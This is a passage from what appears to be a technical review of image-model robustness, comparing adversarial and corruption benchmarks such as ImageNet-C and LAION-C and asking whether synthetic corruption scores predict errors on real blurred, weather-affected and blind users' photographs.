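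Adversarial training worsens the corruption score here, whereas it improved the average on CIFAR-10-C. A likely reason is the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues' $L_2$-trained network was about as accurate on clean pictures as the ordinary one. On ImageNet, the $L_2$ training in the table lowers clean accuracy from 76.1% to 56.1%, so the network mislabels 44% of pictures even before they are corrupted.

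The new version confirms that $L_2$ training generalises better than $L_\infty$ training on ImageNet, but it doesn't test the main result of the first version, the decline that became clear only at an $L_\infty$ training size of 16. Kaufmann and colleagues report no size above 8 in the new version, and UA2 rises from 6.4 to 10.0 as the size grows from 2 to 8.

Some networks without adversarial training do better still. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, has a UA2 of 19.2, although its accuracy falls to zero under PGD with a limit of 4. DINOv2 scores highest, at 27.7. That score may be too high, because the core attacks use the same kind of search that overestimated DINOv2's resistance to $L_\infty$ changes.

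Accuracy also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. A small vision transformer labels 78.5% of clean pictures correctly and averages 69.2% under the core attacks with random settings. Its average falls to 60.0% under attacks computed on a ResNet-50, and to 6.5% under attacks computed on the transformer itself. UA2 assumes an attacker with full access to the model, so it is a harsh measure for a system whose weights stay secret.

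### Averages over attacks of unequal strength

Researchers now also average over attacks that differ greatly in strength. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with seven networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures. Some of their attacks compute a separate change for each picture, and others lay a single pattern over the whole dataset. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

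| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% |
| Trained with labels | 76.1% | 34.5% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% |

Five of the seven networks score below 75% on clean images, but four of those five are more robust to attack than the network trained with labels, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness here as well. The advantage mostly disappears when the networks are part of a system that locates or outlines objects.

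The ordinary ResNet-50's average of 34.5% overstates how often it can withstand an attacker. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, PGD with a limit of 4 reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%. The average is higher because it includes weaker attacks, such as the shared patterns, which took away 38% of MoCoV3's accuracy, compared with 54% for separate changes. Such an average can rank networks that faced the same attacks, but it doesn't estimate the worst case and can't be compared with an average over a different list of attacks.

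### When to report both scores

Corruption results are enough to judge the robustness of a system that faces only accidental faults, provided that they include the worst type of corruption. For example, nobody is attacking a factory camera, so adversarial training could make its model less accurate on ordinary pictures without any benefit.

A system that people try to fool needs both kinds of test. Kaufmann and colleagues mention online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers and change their methods once the blockers catch up. An ad blocker should be tested against attacks that its developers did not train it on. It also has to handle pictures that were blurred or compressed with no intent to fool it.

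Developers of a new training method should report scores for both corruptions and adversarial attacks if they describe it simply as making models robust. Adversarial training can harm results on fog and contrast, and augmentation can halve corruption errors while leaving a model defenceless against attacks. The computation required is a weak reason to leave out either test. A 50-step attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 2.5 million forward passes and as many backward passes, and ImageNet-C takes 3.75 million forward passes.

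Developers should report the attack result with the kind of change allowed, the perturbation budget, the number of steps and restarts, and whether the attacker had the model's weights. They should test several budgets and also run a second, stronger attack. If accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows, they should improve the attack before publishing the number.

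## Testing models trained on web-scale data

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, most of which are sharp and clean. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures gathered from the web with little filtering. These include photographs that are out of focus, grainy, foggy or heavily compressed. When a model trained on them does well on ImageNet-C, the score alone doesn't show whether it copes with unfamiliar distortions or had already seen these ones in training.

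### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C in 2025 to test such models on distortions they are unlikely to have met. The name comes from LAION, a group of public collections of captioned web pictures. Li and colleagues argue that almost every realistic corruption already occurs on the web, so a new distortion has to be artificial. They chose six:

| Distortion | What it does | Weakest level | Strongest level |
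|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14×14 grid | by 50 | by 150 to 255 |
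| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |

(The paper's text describes the mosaic setting as the number of tiles along each side, but its table calls it a tile size, and only that reading makes the weakest level the easiest.)

The photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues merged ImageNet's detailed categories into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and removed any picture that showed objects from two different broad categories. They kept 273 photographs per broad category and applied six distortions at five levels each, which gave 131,040 pictures. With this many pictures, a difference of 3 percentage points between two models is statistically significant.

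The distortion levels are meant to take accuracy from nearly perfect down to guessing, which gives 6.25% with 16 classes. At the strongest level of each distortion, either people or a ViT-B can only guess. A ViT-B is a medium-sized vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of small patches.

### Evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C lies further from web data than ImageNet-C does.

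They first searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures that looked like the test images, but the search didn't measure how common such pictures are. Even rare examples could matter, because the networks that Mintun and colleagues trained learned to handle impulse noise from a very small share of their training pictures.

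Li and colleagues then compared difficulty. On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the stronger models all score about the same, while their LAION-C scores vary widely. This is weaker evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar to the models, because a test can also be hard when its distortions remove information, and Li and colleagues deliberately made the highest intensity levels of LAION-C nearly impossible. They also report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C among nine models trained on the LAION-2B dataset, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. But the four such models in their score table average between 36.4% and 57.3%, a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so most of the 27 points probably comes from differences between intensity levels.

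The third comparison uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of pictures are. A network first turns every picture into a list of numbers, or features. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

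The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the means and covariances of image features in two collections, and is 0 when they match. With features from a CLIP-trained ViT-B, the FID is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. FID uses neither labels nor accuracy, so it is more independent than the comparison of difficulty. However, a very strong version of a familiar distortion would also raise the FID, so it can't fully distinguish a new type of distortion from a familiar one at unusual strength.

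### People and models on the new distortions

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 students. The students sat in a darkened booth and saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 pictures, 300 for each of two distortions, which makes 11,400 trials in all. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels:

| | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ViT-H (CLIP, LAION-2B) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
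|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 67.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance | 97.2% | 93.6% | 88.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
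| Shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 24.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

Li and colleagues' finding that the best models match or beat the best people comes mostly from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers, where the models lead by a wide margin. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model score close to each other, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best-person scores also come from several people, since no student saw all six distortions.

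Some conditions favoured the students and others the models. The students had little time for each picture, but they saw 300 in a row with the same distortion and could get used to it, which the models could not do because they were fixed. Comparing the best student with the best model favoured the models, because only about six students saw each distortion, while dozens of models were tested.

The models' lead on stickers may not reflect better recognition of objects. At the strongest level, the stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models answer from the visible background. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often named something shown on the stickers instead of the object. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the multimodal models of 2026 perform.

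To check whether people and models fail on the same pictures, Li and colleagues computed error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of the pictures, chance gives $p_e=0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If they actually agree on 78%, then $\kappa=0.10/0.32\approx0.31$. A value of 1 would mean identical failures. The models' values ran from about 0 to a little over 0.4, no higher than for older networks in earlier studies.

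People clearly outperformed models in a smaller experiment. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid a half-transparent pattern of polygons over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Six people labelled more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every strength. At the strongest setting, DINOv2-B reached 86.5%, a CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 69.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 26.2%. The people had unlimited time and could see the object through the pattern, and the models were much smaller than the best ones on LAION-C. The human test used only 25 pictures per strength. Whether people or models do better therefore depends on the distortion, the viewing time and the model.

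### Can the pictures be solved?

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had removed everything needed for the right answer. To check, Li and colleagues took the ViT-H from the table and trained it further on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions applied:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
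| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8% | 99.2% |

On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those pictures still contain nearly all the information a network needs. On the strongest mosaics it reached only 47.7%, and some of those pictures may be impossible to classify. Li and colleagues add that the network probably relies on cues that people would not use. The experiment therefore does not show that a person could recognise the objects in these pictures.

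### What LAION-C adds to the question of exposure

EVA-G scores more than three times as high as ResNet-50 on distortions that neither is likely to have seen in training. Recent progress therefore can't come only from exposure to the test corruptions.

The EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and the stickers and shapes also hide parts of the picture. Li and colleagues suggest this training as a possible reason for the models' advantage on such distortions. If they are right, those two distortions are not entirely new to the models, just as overlaid shifts in training made motion blur familiar.

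More web data also doesn't guarantee a better score. A ViT-B trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images, scores 47.1%, while a ViT-B pretrained on LAION-2B scores 36.4%. The second model divides images into coarser patches, which may explain part of the difference.

An obvious objection to LAION-C is that no camera produces a mosaic of other photographs, so a hospital could not use a model's score of 45% on mosaics to judge how well the model would handle images from its scanner. Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are highly artificial, but they argue that realistic distortions would no longer be new to models trained on web-scale data, and that LAION-C stands in for challenges nobody has foreseen.

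The reply is convincing if the aim is to measure generalisation, because familiar distortions can't measure it. It is incomplete as a guide to deployment, since Li and colleagues don't show that models with higher LAION-C scores fail less often when they meet something unexpected in use. LAION-C also ranks models more like ImageNet-C does than the objection implies. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

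### Ordinary corruptions still cause errors

Blur and compression still harm the performance of web-trained models, even if the training data included blurred and compressed images. Liu and colleagues tested six models from two web-trained families, CLIP and DINOv2, on nine image edits, most of them mild. Gaussian noise had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.10 and blur discs had radii of 1 to 5 pixels, so only the stronger settings reach ImageNet-C's range.

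The table gives the accuracy of the most accurate model from each family on ImageNet. CLIP classifies "zero-shot", meaning it compares the picture with a written description of each class and picks the best match. DINOv2 has an added classifier trained on labelled ImageNet pictures.

| Edit | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Frosted glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |
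| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Elastic transformation | 63.5% | 85.0% |
| JPEG | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |

CLIP loses 4.5 points on average and DINOv2 loses 1.9. The conclusion that the models are generally not robust seems fair for CLIP but too harsh for DINOv2 on these pictures. On Food101, a set of food photographs, DINOv2's average loss rises to 4.8 points and its loss under frost rises to 9.1.

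Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of the edits without using labels. Each model turns a picture $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. They edit the picture at several strengths $k$ and find the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings. Its radius is

$$\min\big\{\,r:\ \text{for some centre } c,\ \|f(P(x,k))-c\|_2\le r\ \text{ for every } k\,\big\},$$

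where $P(x,k)$ is the edited picture. The radius is 0 if the edit never changes the embedding, and it can't exceed 1. Across the nine edits, the average radius correlates with the loss of accuracy at 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the model and dataset. A team with unlabelled pictures from its own cameras could use this to find out which edits are likely to cause trouble.

Corrupting the images moved the larger model's embeddings less than the smaller model's in the DINOv2 family, but usually more in the CLIP family.

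Severe corruptions have a much bigger effect. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 labels 66.7% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly but averages only 25.7% on ImageNet-C. The paper doesn't state the severity, but *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.5% for the same model at level 5. The two papers' results differ by at most 4 points on every corruption type, so the 25.7% is almost certainly a level 5 result too.

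In Zeng and colleagues' test, the CLIP model's accuracy ranges from 11.1% on Gaussian noise to 54.1% on brightness. It is 33.3% on JPEG compression, which is very common on the web. An ordinary ResNet-50 is 9 points more accurate than this CLIP model on clean pictures, but it gets about 19% of all level 5 pictures right. CLIP is therefore more robust, but it still mislabels three quarters of the level 5 pictures.

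### How much more training data helps

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They measured the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model gets wrong after a distortion. They call this an attack success rate, but the ImageNet-C part involves no search against a particular model. These are the rates for four CLIP models of size ViT-L/14, over all 19 ImageNet-C corruption types:

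| Model | Training pictures | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.4 billion | 10.4% | 18.7% | 25.8% | 37.9% | 51.6% |
| MetaCLIP FullCC | 2.5 billion | 8.5% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 6.7% | 13.5% | 19.3% | 28.7% | 41.6% |
| EVA02-L-14 | 2 billion | 5.4% | 9.4% | 13.2% | 19.4% | 29.6% |

Training MetaCLIP on six times as many images lowered its failure rate at level 5 by only 6 points. The DFN model, trained on fewer but more carefully filtered images, did better than the larger MetaCLIP. The EVA02 model did best, but it also differs from the others in design and early training, so its lead may not come from the data.

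Across all 36 models and six kinds of image change, including overlaid shapes and artistic styles, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) with one 13.4 points lower. Large models usually also have large training sets, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together. The reduction associated with data then shrank to 0.5 points, while the reduction associated with model size fell only to 12.5. These trends don't establish a cause, because there are only 36 models and they differ in many other ways.

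Web-scale training data helped much less with ImageNet-C than with paintings and sketches of the same objects. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that noise, blur and weather effects are typically missing from training sets. LAION-C starts from the opposite premise, that web-scale training sets already contain such effects.

Neither team counted how often such pictures occur. A likely explanation is that web collections contain many pictures with slight blur or compression but few as damaged as those at level 5, because people seldom post photographs whose subject is hard to make out. ImageNet-C's strongest JPEG setting, for example, is a quality of 7 out of 100, far below what websites normally use. A model could therefore have trained on many examples of a type of corruption but few at that strength.

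### Why a saturated benchmark can still be hard

Li and colleagues consider ImageNet-C too easy for modern models, but CLIP gets only a quarter of the images right in the 2026 papers. Both can be true because the tests differ in three ways.

- **Classes.** Li and colleagues' clearest evidence of a plateau comes from a version with 16 classes, where mistaking one breed of dog for another costs nothing. The CLIP tests use all 1,000 classes.
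- **Severity.** Li and colleagues average over five levels, and the CLIP tests use only the hardest. The EVA02-L-14 model fails on 15% of pictures on average but on 30% at level 5.
- **Models.** Most of Li and colleagues' web-trained models are large and had further training on labelled ImageNet pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16 is fairly small and had no such training.

A test can also be called saturated when it no longer separates the best models, even if they still make errors. In Li and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays above or near 60%, so the models still make many mistakes.

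Training on web data exposes a model to blurred and noisy pictures, which should make ImageNet-C easier. A good score may therefore reflect this exposure rather than generalisation, but a bad score still shows a real weakness. To check whether a good score reflects generalisation, a tester can add LAION-C or another set of unfamiliar distortions. A tester who only wants to know how often the model will mislabel blurred pictures can use the ImageNet-C score as it is, because it doesn't matter to the user why the model copes with blur.

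### Multimodal language models

Researchers have also adapted corruption tests to models that answer written questions about pictures. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), for example, uses a fixed set of distortions modelled on ImageNet-C's and grouped into families. Answers can depend on reading small print, counting objects or locating them, so the distortions that reduce these models' accuracy may differ from those that reduce a classifier's.

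Saxena and colleagues give the most detailed results, for models that include Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B. On MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, about 65% to 90% of the 42 low-severity distortion settings lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, depending on the model. A few lowered it much more, by up to 10.8 points among the nine models that answered directly.

How bad an image looked did not reliably predict how much performance the model lost. Slight frosted glass blur and resizing artifacts could reduce performance as much as strong JPEG compression, or more. Resizing is a particular concern because programs often do it automatically before the model receives the image. Someone who checks a few distorted images by eye and finds them readable could easily miss these effects.

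### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, and report the share of attempts that succeed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) adds seven kinds of change to these tasks, including sensor noise, which covers blurred and otherwise degraded camera images. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position reduced success the most, from 95% to below 30%.

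*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, built on the language model Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded on 90.2% of 1,601 sensor-noise tasks, compared with 96.8% of the standard tasks. The model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) succeeded on 74.2% of the same sensor-noise tasks. It did better on motion blur (87.8%) and frosted glass blur (85.7%) than on three other distortions, including zoom blur and Gaussian blur. On those three, it succeeded on 61% to 69% of tasks overall, and on only 39% to 47% at the highest severity.

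*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different model, SmolVLA. The experiment distorted images from the main camera but not from the camera on the robot's wrist. In 200 attempts per distortion, SmolVLA succeeded 70.0% of the time with motion blur and 65.5% with frosted glass blur, but 43.0% with Gaussian blur and 39.0% with zoom blur.

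The strength of a corruption can make a large difference. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a version of GR00T N1.7 tuned for LIBERO succeeded on 67% of attempts with slight defocus blur, 64% with moderate blur and 47% with strong blur. The strength of compression had no clear effect, and success rates were 61.5%, 67% and 65% from the weakest to the strongest level.

Frosted glass blur was the worst of the nine edits for CLIP ViT-L/14 but among the mildest for SmolVLA and the SimpleMemVLA model. A plausible reason, given in *SimpleMemVLA*, is that frosted glass blur smears texture but leaves the scene's layout intact, while zoom blur shifts the apparent positions of objects and strong Gaussian blur erases their edges. A robot arm has to locate an object to grasp it, so developers can't rely on a classifier's results to choose which distortions to test on a robot.

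## Whether the score predicts errors on real images and in other tasks

A team that picks a model by its ImageNet-C score assumes that the model with the fewest errors on simulated blur and fog will also make the fewest on real blurry or foggy photographs. Some groups that tested this on real photographs found that the ranking carries over well, while others found almost no connection.

### Real blur

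For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They kept 1,000 photographs from 100 classes and called the set Real Blurry Images. The table compares ten networks on these photographs and on the four blurs in ImageNet-C. All but the last are versions of ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean error | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
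|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretrained on about 14 million images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| With attention modules (CBAM) | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial training ($L_\infty$) | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle-noise training | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylized pictures in training | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
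| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

The columns for synthetic and real blur rank the networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Clean error predicts the error on real blur much less well, with a rank correlation of 0.47. DeepAugment with AugMix, for example, has a slightly higher clean error than the ordinary ResNet-50 but makes the fewest errors on both kinds of blur. For these ten networks, the synthetic test adds information that a clean test set doesn't contain.

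Training methods that reduce error on synthetic blur reduce it less on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur, while speckle-noise training lowers it by 3 points on synthetic blur and 1.8 on real blur. ResNet-50 has similar errors on the two sets, so the smaller gains are not due to less room for improvement. They may be smaller because a blurry photograph can also be dark or badly framed, and training that helps with blur need not help with those problems.

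With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The benefit of speckle-noise training could therefore be due to chance, and the four networks with error rates between 54.2% and 54.8% are effectively tied. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings on real blur and on artistic pictures a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The blur result is good evidence that synthetic blur can rank training methods for real blur, but that description is too strong for it because it covers one family of corruptions and ten closely related networks.

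### New photographs without damage

Taori, Dave and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They tested 204 ImageNet models on synthetic changes, including 38 image corruptions, and on seven collections of unmodified pictures. The collections included ImageNetV2, which three of the researchers had helped make by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

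A generally better model tends to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues adjust for clean accuracy, as the relative mCE does. Their measure is effective robustness,

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the new one. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new set that one would expect from a model with that ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a line, on a rescaled accuracy axis, to 78 models trained without any robustness method. On ImageNetV2 the fit is almost perfect.

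They then compared effective robustness to corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for the remaining models, which had special training or extra data. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would be none. Several models did far better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on ImageNetV2.

This result is weaker evidence against corruption benchmarks than it may seem, because ImageNetV2 contains new, uncorrupted photographs, so a network's ability to cope with blur or noise hardly matters there. Taori and colleagues say that a particular corruption might still predict a particular natural shift, but they rule out using the average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness.

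Effective robustness, like the relative mCE, also has the weakness that an inaccurate model can score well. On one set of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Photographs taken by blind people

A stronger challenge comes from photographs that do have flaws. Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, assembled 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones because they wanted to know what was in front of them. Paid workers marked which of 200 ImageNet categories each one shows, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them. For most of the photographs, an earlier project had also recorded quality flaws. The table gives the average loss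 of accuracy for 100 models, compared with photographs marked as free of flaws:

| Flaw | Photographs | Loss of accuracy | Counterpart in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 points | None |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 points | Four blurs |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 points | None |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points | Brightness |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points | None |
| Object obscured | 169 | 17.5 points | None |

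The most common flaw and the two most harmful ones have no counterpart among ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types. The figures for the last three flaws are uncertain because few photographs have them.

For all flaws combined, the loss is 10.3 points. This is probably an underestimate, because the flawed and flaw-free groups overlap. A photograph needed only two votes out of five to be placed in either group, and the group sizes imply that at least 1,995 photographs are in both.

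Across 90 models, a gain of 10 points on ImageNet-C went with a gain of only 5.6 points on the flawed photographs, and for blur alone with 4.2 points. The connection disappears altogether when one looks at a single network with different training. These are accuracies from Bafghi and Gurari's full list:

| Network | ImageNet-C | Flawed photographs | Photographs without flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 37.1% | 47.7% |
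| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 48.3% | 35.9% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 52.9% | 34.9% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-50 with both | 56.7% | 34.1% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.1% | 43.3% | 51.3% |

The four ResNet-50s rank in exactly the reverse order on the flawed photographs as on ImageNet-C. Someone building an app for blind users who chose among these five networks by ImageNet-C score would pick the one that does worst on the flawed photographs.

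Bafghi and Gurari suspect that developers have fitted their robustness methods too closely to synthetic corruptions, but the last column suggests a different explanation. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 3.0 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50 on flawed photographs and 3.2 points lower on unflawed ones, so the training seems to have made it worse at this kind of photograph in general. Flaws lower its score by 10.4 points, almost the same as the 10.6 points for the ordinary network.

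Blind people's photographs differ from web photographs in content as well as quality. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) reports that popular benchmarks leave out objects such as guide canes, which CLIP recognises less well than objects that everyone uses. Bafghi and Gurari test models only on ImageNet categories, so missing categories can't explain their results, but unfamiliar scenes and viewpoints could.

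It is still disappointing that the training did not reduce the accuracy lost to the flaws, since about half of the flawed photographs are blurred. Problems with framing and rotation may have hidden an improvement on blur. Accuracy on the blurred photographs alone would show whether they did, but Bafghi and Gurari report results for each flaw only for the five most accurate models.

### The kind of shift or the models compared

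The results differ mostly because the studies test different kinds of shift. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 7 points on real blur but loses to it by 3 on photographs taken by blind people. Both comparisons use the same two models, so the choice of models can't explain the difference.

The two sides also agree on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix lowers ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, and Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same network. Hendrycks and colleagues also found a shift that augmentation hardly helps with. A network trained to classify North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on other North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones, and the best augmentation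 only reduced the French figure to 55.4%. Training on distorted pictures seems to help with changes in texture and fine detail but do little for changes in places or objects.

How well the score appears to predict other errors depends on which models are compared. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly compared versions of one network with similar clean errors, so most of the differences came from training. In a group that mixes old and new networks, clean accuracy accounts for much of the ranking on any test. Increasing network size helps more consistently than augmentation in these results, since ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, on real blur and on photographs taken by blind people.

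### Street scenes in real weather

The largest recent comparison is on semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The usual score is the mean Intersection over Union (mIoU). This is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all classes.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow and at night. These are the correlations between the models' mIoU scores:

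| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall correlation is fairly high, and replacing the mean with each model's worst corruption raised it slightly. The low correlation for night is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness function only makes pictures brighter. The low correlation for fog is more worrying, because the fog function is supposed to imitate exactly what the cameras recorded.

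The figures from Agnihotri and colleagues don't support their conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. They correlate raw scores, so part of the 0.759 may only reflect that better models do better everywhere, which is the effect that Taori and colleagues set out to remove. To show that the synthetic test is worth running, they would also need the correlation between clean Cityscapes scores and ACDC scores. If that were just as high, the clean test would predict scores in real weather equally well. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison with ACDC and reaches the same conclusion as Agnihotri and colleagues, again from correlations between scores on the two sets.

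Researchers still use corruption tests in late 2026, partly because they allow controlled comparisons whether or not the corruptions are realistic. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a paper on segmenting aerial and satellite pictures, points out that a controlled test keeps the same classes and reference labels for clean and corrupted pictures, so any change in the score is directly comparable. Real photographs of a foggy street show different cars from photographs of the same street in sunshine, so a change in the score may not be due to the fog alone.

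### Fog and blur that follow the scene

ImageNet-C's fog is as thick in front of a nearby object as in front of a distant one, because the function has no information about distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface visible at each pixel. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

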